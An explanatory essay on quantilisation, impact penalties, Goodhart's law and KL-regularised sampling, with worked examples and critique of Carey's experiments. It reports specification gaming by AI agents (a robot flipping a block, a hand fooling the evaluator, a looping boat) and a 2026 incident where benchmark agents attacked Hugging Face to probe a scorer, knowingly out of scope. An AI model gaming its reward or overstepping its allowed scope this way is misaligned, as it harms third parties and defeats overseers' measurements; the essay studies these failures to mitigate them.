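# Quantilisation and impact regularisation, alone and combined

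## Proxy goals, optimisation pressure and side effects

Quantilisation and impact regularisation are two methods for limiting the harm an AI system does when its designers have given it an imperfect goal. A quantiliser picks at random among the better options in a distribution of actions its designers trust, instead of taking the highest-scoring action it can find. An impact regulariser still looks for the highest score, but it subtracts a penalty for changing the world. Quantilisation dates from 2015, and researchers were circulating proposals for impact penalties by that year. Both methods fit what Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe as error tolerance in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where the designer accepts that the goal will contain mistakes and tries to build a system that behaves tolerably anyway.

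### Agents, scores and proxies

In this literature, an agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. After each action, its environment returns an observation and often a reward, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which may name one action for each situation or spread probability over several. A utility function also gives a score, but it scores states of the world, whereas a reward is a signal the agent receives. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the two terms because signals can mislead. For example, a good photograph of a sandwich held up to a camera produces the right pixels even though no sandwich is there.

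Actions have uncertain results, so an agent compares their expected utilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If utility is gigabytes freed, a plan with a 90% chance of freeing 10 gigabytes and a 10% chance of freeing none has an expected utility of 9. The textbook agent calculates this for every available action and takes the action with the highest total, written arg maxₐ E[U(a)]. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that most optimisation is some variant of this, with a space of options, a function that scores them, and a search for an option that scores high.

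Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they make U a proxy utility, something that usually correlates with it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They retell the case of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

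Designers can try to specify the goal more fully, but it is easy to miss a requirement. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues note that the designers would also have had to require that the block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face be aligned with the blue block. Designers can instead train a model of the reward on human judgements, since people often find it easier to recognise success than to define it. This helps, but the human judgement is then the proxy. In one experiment, an agent with a grasping task learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, so that the evaluator thought it had grasped the object. Other gaps come from assumptions the designer never considered, and careful drafting does not reliably catch those.

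An action's hidden cost, c, is the harm it does that U leaves out, and its true value is U − c. Hidden cost also includes unearned score. The agent that flipped the Lego block received a full reward without stacking anything, so the hidden cost of the flip was at least as large as the reward.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy that guides ordinary choices well can be a terrible guide to extreme ones. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

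The AI counterpart of the "pressure" in Goodhart's sentence is optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a selection process favours high-scoring options over ordinary ones. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a selector that accepts only states whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold increases the pressure. They then distinguish four mechanisms by which the link between proxy and goal breaks down.

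Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Suppose an option's proxy score is its true worth plus random noise, with both drawn from normal distributions of mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true worth of 2. Selecting harder for the score still raises expected true worth in this model, but only by half as much as the score. An agent can correct for this gap with a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards typical values. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which true worth has variance 1 and the measurement errs by exactly +10 or −10, with equal probability. If typical worth is around zero, a reading of 10.5 almost certainly means a true worth of 0.5, so the correction removes nearly all the noise. They also note that the calculation often requires too much computation to be practical, and that it is reliable only if the agent's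 prior beliefs describe the world well.

Extremal failure is more dangerous, because the search leaves the region in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for. The relation between readings and storm damage holds up to that speed and then breaks down. Weak selection may never reach that point, so a designer who tests the system under low optimisation pressure may see no warning. The Bayesian correction is also less reliable here, because it depends on the agent's prior beliefs to identify a bad plan, and a hard search finds the plans that look best under those beliefs.

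Causal failure happens when someone acts on the proxy and the action breaks the proxy's link to the goal, as when a person carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial failure, other agents exploit the proxy. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, roughly, that the four kinds of failure appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation grows stronger. Dealing with regressional failure therefore teaches a designer little about adversarial failure.

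The damage done by over-optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour Goodhart effects, including harmful ones. This matters for AI because the errors people worry about most are rare and very large.

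A modest target does not reduce the optimisation pressure. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which spends every resource it has on making sure that it really did make 1,000 and that its sensors counted correctly. Each extra check raises the probability of success slightly, so an expected utility maximiser has no reason to stop checking.

### Extreme scores and side effects

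An agent can cause harm without reaching an extreme score on its proxy goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over. The box arrives where the designer wanted it, so the reward measured box-moving accurately. But the reward assigns zero value to the vase, so an agent pursuing it will break the vase to save a second.

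The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for. A large change is not a side effect if it is the purpose of the task. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system builds a house for a homeless family. The change in the family's life is large but intended, whereas tearing down nearby houses for their materials is a side effect. Designers could penalise each such harm by name, but a room contains many things a system could break, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them all. They also give a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average, which is that the present state of the world partly reflects what people prefer, and disruption tends to move the world away from what they prefer.

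By contrast, the boat in the racing game *Coast Runners*, another of Krakovna and colleagues' cases, harmed no bystanders. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks, so its score no longer tracked its progress in the race.

So either harm can occur without the other, though in practice they occur together. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Optimising the proxy harder does more damage to whatever the proxy omits. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilisation, gives an example in the abstract printed in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research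 Institute (MIRI). She imagines a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash.

One way to tell the two harms apart is to ask whether the damage would still occur if the agent searched less hard for a high score. The boat might stop circling, since an agent that merely did better than most human players could well finish the race, but the vase would still break if the short path runs through it. Quantilisation mainly addresses harm at the extreme of the score, because it limits how far into the top of the range the agent reaches. Impact regularisation mainly addresses harm done as a side effect, because it penalises changes that U ignores. Taylor and colleagues list the two as separate research problems, called mild optimisation and impact measures, and expect that a very capable system with both properties, as well as cautious concepts,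 would be much easier to use safely than a literal maximiser. In 2016 this was a hope for a research programme, and they had no construction to support it.

A recent incident involved both harms. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. The evaluation group METR then examined the agents' transcripts and messages. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)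 concludes instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks that a flaw in the benchmark had made impossible. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The score was a proxy for hacking skill and did not account for effects on Hugging Face's systems. The incident fits the pattern, but METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so its cause remains unsettled.

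### Six plans for freeing disk space

A small invented example makes the quantities concrete. An agent must free disk space on a server, and it has six plans.

| Plan | γ | U | I | c | True value, U − c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: do nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: clear temporary files | 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C: compress old logs | 0.20 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| D: delete old backups | 0.08 | 8 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
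| E: wipe the disk | 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| F: move files to another team's server and overwrite theirs | 0.01 | 9 | 0 | 100 | −91 |

The column γ gives the base distribution, which is the probability that a trusted human administrator would choose each plan. U is the proxy utility and rises with the space freed. I is an impact measure's reading, and c is the hidden cost, on the same scale as U. The agent can see γ, U and I but not c, which its designers also cannot see when they write the goal.

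Plan F has a measured impact of zero, even though the other team loses its files, because the measure covers only the agent's own server.

When ordered by U, the plans illustrate Goodhart's law. True value rises in step with the proxy from A to B to C, so a designer who had seen only those three plans would call U an excellent measure. The relation fails at D, and fails more severely at F and E. The errors have the long tail that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about. The administrator's choice has no hidden cost nine times in ten, but one time in fifty the hidden cost is 100.

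An agent that maximises U ignores γ and always picks E, wiping the disk, because E has the highest proxy utility on the list, 10. E's true value is −90. The administrator, choosing with the probabilities in γ, would wipe the disk one time in a hundred and average a true value of 0.83, more than 90 points better.

Suppose the designers notice plan E and forbid it. The maximiser switches to plan F, which has the next-highest score, and the true value falls to −91. If they forbid F as well, it deletes the backups, which has a true value of −2. It compresses the old logs, the plan worth most to its owners, only after a third ban. Somebody has to think of each bad plan before it can be forbidden.

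## Quantilisation: choosing at random among the better options

A q-quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution γ, ranked by expected proxy utility. With q = 0.1, it draws at random from the best tenth of what γ would produce. Jessica Taylor defined it in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 paper for the AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society.

Taylor's idea is a more precise version of an older one, satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Satisficing is weak as a safety measure because an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold may well wipe the disk, which frees enough space to clear any threshold the designers might set. A quantiliser can also choose to wipe the disk, but γ limits how often it does so.

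### The procedure

Suppose the agent has a list of actions, the probability that γ gives to each, and a way to calculate expected U. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected U, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the ranking and add up the actions' probabilities under γ, stopping when the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
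3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1.
5. Draw one action at random with those probabilities.

In the disk-space example with q = 0.2, plans E, F and D come first and have a combined probability of 0.10 under γ. Plan C comes next with a probability of 0.20, but only half of that fits within the 0.2 limit. Dividing by 0.2 gives a 5% chance of E, 5% of F, 40% of D and 50% of C.

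The fraction q refers to probability, not the number of actions. Plans D, E and F are half the list, but they make up only the top 10% of the administrator's behaviour because the administrator seldom chooses them.

At q = 1 the agent keeps the whole distribution and imitates γ. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent's choice approaches the highest-scoring action that γ could produce. An ordinary maximiser can also choose actions to which γ assigns zero probability.

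An agent can approximate the procedure by drawing many actions from γ, scoring them and picking at random from the top fraction q. This takes at least 1/q draws and preferably many more, so it is cheap at q = 0.1 and hopeless at one in a billion. (Taking the single best draw is a common shortcut with slightly different properties.)

### A ceiling on expected harm

A quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as γ does. Step 4 multiplies probabilities by 1/q, and the earlier steps only remove some. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a, then

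Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The ratio Q(a)/γ(a) is the density ratio, so a q-quantiliser has a density ratio of at most 1/q for every action. Now multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost c(a), provided that c is never negative, and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is γ's. So a 0.1-quantiliser does at most ten times the expected harm of γ, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. The main attraction of the method is that the designers don't need to know what c is, because the inequality holds for every non-negative c, including harms they have never thought of.

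This guarantee holds only for policies with a density ratio of at most 1/q. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, and that action is the only one with any hidden cost, then the policy's expected hidden cost is more than 1/q times that of γ.

Limiting the density ratio to 1/q caps the probability of each action a at γ(a)/q. To maximise the expected proxy utility U within these caps, the designers give the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantiliser does this, so no other policy within the caps has a higher expected U.

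It also explains why a capable agent should choose at random. An agent that always takes the same action a has a density ratio of 1/γ(a), which is very large if a is rare under γ. If that action carries the unknown harm, the agent incurs all of it every time. Spreading the probability over many actions limits the harm from any single mistake in U.

Randomness can become unnecessary if the designers know the full probability distribution of the proxy's errors. They could then calculate the best percentile of the ranking and have the agent always take the action there. But small mistakes about the distribution could shift that percentile a lot, whereas the quantiliser's guarantee does not depend on the distribution.

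### Quantilising the six plans

Applied to the disk-space example, the procedure gives these averages:

| Policy | U | Hidden cost c | True value, U − c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximiser (always E) | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 8.30 | 28 | −19.7 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | 7.15 | 14 | −6.85 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.7 | 5.19 | 4 | 1.19 |
| Sampling from γ (q = 1) | 3.63 | 2.8 | 0.83 |

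A 0.1-quantiliser is far less harmful than the maximiser, but much worse than leaving the job to the administrator. Its true value is positive only when q is above about 0.49, and exceeds the administrator's only when q is above about 0.62. True value peaks at q = 0.7, where the quantiliser never chooses plan A (doing nothing) and chooses the other plans in the same proportions as the administrator. Raising q further only brings plan A back.

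In all four rows with a q, the hidden cost is exactly 2.8/q, the most the guarantee permits, because the three highest-scoring plans (D, E and F) carry all of the hidden cost. The example is therefore a worst case for quantilisation. If the harmful plans scored in the middle of the ranking, a small q would skip them.

The optimality result is about U, and a policy that scores lower on U can have a much higher true value. The administrator compresses the old logs (plan C) a fifth of the time, so always choosing plan C has a density ratio of 5. The 0.2-quantiliser has the same density ratio and a higher average U (7.15 against 6), but its true value is −6.85, while plan C's is 6. The designers cannot rely on plan C being better, because they do not know that it is harmless. As far as they know, plan C could account for all of the administrator's average hidden cost of 2.8, in which case always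 choosing it would have a hidden cost of 14 and a true value of −8.

### What happens when actions have hidden benefits

The guarantee assumes that an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better. Carey (2019) examined what happens when that assumption fails in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In his robust reward problem, the designers supply a score U and some demonstrations of the task. True performance is U plus an implicit reward, which the agent never observes. Implicit reward is hidden cost with the sign reversed, and the demonstrations serve as γ.

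The agent knows only that the demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k. The reasoning is that a decent teacher may leave something out of the instructions but does not keep making the same mistake while demonstrating the job. A policy's guaranteed value is then its lowest expected true value across all implicit rewards within that limit.

Suppose first that hidden benefits have an upper limit b, while hidden costs can be any size. Quantilising gives the best guarantee in this case, and its guaranteed value is

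E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

When b is zero, this is the original result. The last term appears because the demonstrations' average may have depended on hidden benefits from the low-scoring actions that a quantiliser discards. With k = 2.8, the 0.7-quantiliser in the disk-space example has a guaranteed value of 1.19 when b = 0 but only 0.76 when b = 1. Imitating the administrator guarantees 0.83 in both cases, so imitation is the safer choice here whenever b is above 0.83.

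Carey also proved that if a policy gives any probability to an action that never occurs under γ, its guaranteed value has no lower limit. This is a problem for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much force to apply to a joint. Each exact value has zero probability under γ, so an agent that settles on one loses its guarantee, even if its objective includes a bonus for resembling the demonstrations.

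The second case reverses the limits, so that hidden costs cannot exceed some ceiling m but hidden benefits can be any size. Maximising U then guarantees at least the highest available score minus m, and imitation guarantees the demonstrations' average score minus k. One of these two always gives the best guarantee. In the disk-space example, a ceiling of 5 would favour the maximiser, with a guaranteed value of 5, whereas a ceiling of 100 would favour imitation. (As printed, Carey's theorem claims that no policy can guarantee more than either figure, which contradicts the two guarantees whenever they differ. His proof supports a weaker claim, that every policy guarantees at most a weighted average of the two, and the conclusion needs only that.)

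If hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, imitating γ is the only policy with any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose the first action has a huge hidden cost and the second has a hidden benefit that cancels it out in γ's average. The policy then incurs more of the cost and gets less of the benefit than γ does.

In the six-plan example, suppose that doing nothing (plan A) has a hidden benefit of 10, perhaps because another team needs the files as they are, and that wiping the disk (plan E) has a hidden cost of 400 instead of 100. The administrator's average hidden cost and average true value are still 2.8 and 0.83. But the 0.7-quantiliser discards plan A and keeps plan E, so its average true value falls from 1.19 to −3.1.

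Real tasks plausibly include some of each kind. For an agent with broad freedom to act, ordinary actions can have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad. MIRI acknowledged this when it announced Taylor's paper, listing ordinary actions with very high or very low expected utility among the situations quantilisers handle badly. The original assumption is more believable for narrow work, such as clearing a disk, where a routine action rarely does much unexpected good. Even then, quantilising is useful only if U rises steeply enough among fairly common actions. If U barely varies, a smaller q adds risk for almost no gain.

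### Tests in three simulated games

Carey then tried the method on three modified games from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard environments for training agents. In each game the agent saw a flawed score, and Carey judged the agent by a different one.

| Game | Recorded human runs | Proxy | True performance | What the maximiser learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Speed in reaching the finish | To stay on the right-hand hill |
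| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | To trap the ball there |

To make a quantiliser, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. He trained the imitator on all the runs, and the maximiser by trial and error on the proxy alone. The paper is inconsistent about which values of q he used. Its methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the text discusses a result at 0.01.

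The quantilisers had higher true performance than the maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantiliser also substantially outperformed the imitator, but larger values of q gave no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

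The pattern is also the opposite of what the theory suggests. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. This condition does not hold in Hopper, yet quantilisation helped most there, probably because human runs with more forward lean also tended to perform better, so selecting for lean also selected better runs.

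Two practical problems make the results hard to interpret. First, the guarantee applies to the exact distribution Q, but the network learns an approximation from a sample of runs. At q = 0.01, it has only about 38 runs to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Second, a working quantiliser should score higher on the proxy as q falls. Carey found this in Mountain Car and Hopper but saw no clear trend in Video Pinball, so the networks there may not have been quantilising in any useful sense. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour beats maximising a bad proxy, but weak evidence that choosing the better human runs beats copying all of them.

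There is no established way to train a quantiliser for more demanding work. One suggestion is to train two systems against each other. The first proposes actions that score well on U, and the second bets on whether each action came from the first system or from γ. This pushes the first system to keep its density ratio low. A related idea is to protect only against hidden costs that a trained model could learn to recognise. This makes the problem tractable but no longer guarantees protection against every possible harm. One contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training quantilisers an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia-style entry last edited in 2024, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

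### Where the base distribution comes from

The quantiliser's safety depends on γ. The administrator wipes the disk one time in a hundred, so a 0.1-quantiliser wipes it one time in ten. The quantiliser protects against disasters only if their probability under γ is much smaller than q. If a catastrophic action has a probability of one in a million under γ, a 0.01-quantiliser takes it at most one time in ten thousand.

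A uniform distribution over all possible plans would not do this. Useful plans are a tiny share of those plans, so q would have to be very small for the agent to achieve anything, and we would have no reason to expect harmful high-scoring plans to be rarer than harmless ones.

The usual proposal is to weight each action in γ by how likely a human is to take it. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. It could lower cancer rates by making people die of some other disease first, and a badly written goal might score that plan highly. If the plan has a very low probability under γ, the quantiliser is unlikely to choose it. The same applies to seizing resources or handing the job to a maximiser, provided that those actions are also very improbable under γ.

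However, a very accurate model of a person can leave the quantiliser with little to choose from. Given enough detail about the administrator and the situation, the model might predict with near certainty that the administrator will clear the temporary files. Then γ puts almost all its probability on that plan, and the top tenth of γ is mostly that plan too, so the quantiliser mostly imitates the administrator while using more computation than imitation would. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but there is no reason to trust that spread, because it would reflect the model's errors more than anything about the administrator.

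One answer is to model what the person might have done if different ideas had come to mind. The administrator may have left the logs uncompressed only because they did not think of compressing them, which is no sign that compression is a bad idea. A model could vary the person's first thoughts while keeping their judgement the same. This would give γ some useful variety, but the designers would have to decide which thoughts count as normal.

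A language model trained only to predict human text is another possible source for γ, since designers can draw as many samples from it as they like. The samples will include the kinds of mistakes and malice found in human writing, so designers would still need to know how often the samples are harmful. Whatever its source, γ must be broad enough to include plans better than the typical one, while keeping average harm low.

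### How small q can be

If the designers know a limit k on γ's average hidden cost, and hidden costs are never negative, they can calculate the best q, which maximises the guaranteed value, E_Q[U] − k/q. In the disk-space example, a limit of 0.1 gives a best q of 0.1 and a guaranteed value of 7.3. A limit of 0.5 raises the best q to 0.3 and lowers the guaranteed value to 5.1. With a limit equal to the true average of 2.8, the best q is 0.7. If the lowest limit the designers can give is 4, no q has a positive guaranteed value, and they would do better to leave the system switched off.

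They still have to find k. A more systematic version of the calculation starts from a generalisation bound, which is a limit on a model's average error on new cases like the ones it learned from. The simplest way to get one is to hold back some labelled data and measure the error on it. In this version, the agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, learned from outcomes that people have rated, instead of a single U. The bound limits how badly this distribution describes the true utility on average under γ.

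The density-ratio inequality then extends the bound to other policies. If a policy takes no action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, its average error is at most 1/q times γ's (after adding a constant to the error measure so that it is never negative). The agent considers every utility function that stays within the limit and picks the policy with the best worst case. Nobody has to set q by hand, and a more reliable proxy leads to a smaller q. In some cases the best policy also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are noisiest, so it is not quite a quantiliser.

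This seems a better way to set q than picking a number that sounds cautious. But the bound covers only situations that resemble the labelled data, and people can label only outcomes they can judge. The bound also allows strong optimisation only when the proxy is extremely reliable, so designers under pressure to get more from the system would be tempted to relax it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about locating the limit. They build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the damage from over-optimising a proxy depends on how common its very large errors are. Measuring those errors would require a mathematical statement of the true goal, and designers who had one would not need a proxy. So nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit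 on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

They mainly discuss optimisation during training, whereas q limits the choice of actions, but the difficulty is similar. Among the six plans, the break comes between C and D, and nothing about U shows where it is. Their further claim, that active harm is the plausible default for such systems, is less well supported. It depends on the argument that errors can grow along each of the many dimensions a proxy leaves out, and the theorems behind it cover only particular families of distributions.

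The designers of a quantiliser need to estimate k, but they don't need to know where the break is. This is a real advantage, because k describes behaviour that people have already observed, whereas the behaviour of an untried maximiser has to be predicted. Unfortunately, rare disasters can dominate an average without showing up in the data. Suppose the designers watch the administrator do thirty jobs and work out the harm afterwards. There is a 55% chance that they never see plan E or F. If they see neither, and plan D turns up at its usual rate, they will estimate k at 0.8 and choose q = 0.3, expecting a true value of at least 4.1 but getting −2.57.

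### Objections

One objection is that a quantiliser is just a maximiser with a limit on the length of its output. On this view, a q-quantiliser does as well on any goal as a perfect optimiser that must describe its chosen strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. That limit is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. If the objection is right, anyone who thinks that restricting an AI system's output is an inadequate safeguard should think the same of quantilisation.

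Suppose γ favours strategies with short descriptions. Roughly 2ⁿ strategies take n bits to describe, and the best of them has probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantiliser with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ will score at least as well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of strategies that resembles a fair sample. If the list has a few times 2ⁿ entries, at least one will almost certainly fall in the top 2⁻ⁿ. The optimiser can specify that entry by its number, which takes about n bits plus a constant.

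The constant matters because ten extra bits multiply 1/q by 1,024 and loosen the ceiling on harm by the same factor. The assumption about γ also matters, since a catastrophe may have a very short description and still be something that people almost never do, in which case a γ modelled on people gives it almost no probability. And the equivalence concerns scores on the goal, whereas the case for quantilising depends on hidden cost, which can differ greatly between two policies with the same score. The objection is correct that a quantiliser with a tiny q is a strong optimiser. At 40 bits, q is about one in a trillion, so calling the quantiliser mild would be misleading.

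A different objection comes from chess. Engines beat people partly by playing moves that people misjudge, and these could include many moves that the person and the engine both rate highly, but for different reasons. A quantiliser with human play as its γ could therefore choose moves that look ordinary but lead somewhere the human did not foresee. This is welcome in chess when the engine shares the human's goal of winning, but it might not be if the agent's goal is flawed. An agent that understands the world much better than its designers could reach an outcome they would hate through a series of actions they find unremarkable.

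For a single decision, the guarantee still addresses this. If people would very rarely take an action that leads to the bad outcome, the quantiliser takes it at most 1/q times as often as they would, however well it understands the consequences. The guarantee is weaker when the outcome builds up over many moves, and MIRI's announcement already noted that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

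Designers could also have the agent play in short stretches and score each stretch by the person's opinion of the position at its end. The agent would then keep finding positions that the person recognises as good but would need luck to reach. It should play much better than the person, though less well than an unrestricted engine. However, the scheme depends on the person's judgement of positions, which the chess example gives reason to doubt.

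A more basic limitation is that quantilising works only if hidden harm and proxy score are favourably related. Ideally, many actions score well and do little harm, while far fewer score slightly higher and do great harm. With a suitable q, the agent then chooses mostly from the first group. If q is too large, the agent picks too many mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it picks only harmful ones. In the six-plan example, only a narrow range of q avoids both mistakes. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no value of q will help, because the proxy itself is a very poor guide.

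Designers can study how U varies across γ, but they cannot see c, so they may not know which of these situations they are in. Changing the cut-off does not remove the problem. An agent could choose among all actions that score within, say, 20% of the maximum, which would exclude mediocre plans when better ones exist. In the disk-space example, this rule selects D, E and F, the same three plans as a 0.1-quantiliser, so the true value is still −19.7. The rule also loses the fixed ceiling on the density ratio, because actions near the maximum may be extremely rare under γ. It is more promising to choose tasks with an easy, safe solution, for instance by leaving the agent the tools and materials for the job, so that γ contains plenty of good plans.

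## Best-of-n sampling and divergence penalties as approximations

Developers of language models already do something close to quantilising. They start from a reference model, usually one trained to predict or imitate human text, and shift its outputs towards higher scores while keeping them close to what it would otherwise produce. In the terms used so far, the reference model is γ and each output is an action. The score U often comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer.

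Best-of-n sampling, a common method, generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), retrains the model to maximise U minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. This penalty measures change in the policy, whereas an impact penalty measures change in the world. Both methods can be compared with a q-quantiliser using the density ratio, which is the probability that a policy takes an action divided by the action's probability under γ. For a q-quantiliser, this ratio never exceeds 1/q.

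### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n outputs from γ and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return an output a only if a is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × γ(a). So the density ratio of best-of-n to γ is at most n. If hidden costs are never negative, its expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times γ's. Best-of-10 has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantiliser.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the exact distribution. Suppose the actions are ranked from lowest score to highest, and Fᵢ is the total probability under γ of action i and everything below it. Action i is selected when all n draws fall at or below i but not all fall below it, which has probability Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the disk-space example and also includes a policy trained under a KL penalty, which the next subsection explains.

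| Policy | U | Hidden cost c | True value, U − c | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 8.30 | 28 | −19.7 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 7.52 | 23.0 | −15.5 | 9.6 | 1.31 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 8.42 | 50.6 | −42.2 | 34.3 | 1.96 |

Best-of-10 does slightly less harm than the quantiliser here, but it scores lower on U. The quantiliser raises the probability of everything above its cut-off by the same factor. Best-of-n raises it most at the top of the ranking and less further down, so its output ranks lower on average for the same maximum density ratio. If no single action is very likely under γ, a 0.1-quantiliser's output is on average at the 95th percentile of γ. Best-of-n needs n = 19 to match that, which nearly doubles the bound on harm.

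Best-of-n also gives only coarse control, because n must be a whole number. The mildest setting above plain imitation is n = 2, which has the same bound as q = 0.5 and already has a true value of −0.36 in the disk-space example. The best quantiliser in that example uses q = 0.7, which no value of n matches.

### Why a KL limit does not cap expected cost

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a trained model has moved from its reference model. For a policy π,

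KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/γ(a)).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the actions that π takes. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A q-quantiliser has a KL divergence of at most log(1/q), which is 2.30 nats at q = 0.1.

A limit on an average of logarithms still lets a few actions have an enormous density ratio. Suppose γ takes some action once in a billion times, and the action has a hidden cost of 10⁸. It adds 0.1 to γ's expected hidden cost. Now take a policy that chooses this action 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like γ. Its KL divergence is

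0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats,

but its expected hidden cost is a million. A 0.1-quantiliser would take the action at most once in 100 million times, so the action could add no more than 1 to its expected cost. The developers could not fix this by choosing a KL limit that just permits a 0.1-quantiliser. At 2.30 nats, a policy could take the action about 13% of the time, at an expected cost of 13 million.

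If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that a KL limit keeps the average error from changing by more than M√(KL/2). In the one-in-a-billion example this bound is about 27 million, which is correct but too large to be useful.

RLHF usually applies a penalty instead of a fixed limit, so the model maximises E[U] − β × KL. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy for this objective. That policy's density ratio for an action a is exp(U(a)/β)/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising U(a) by β multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.7.

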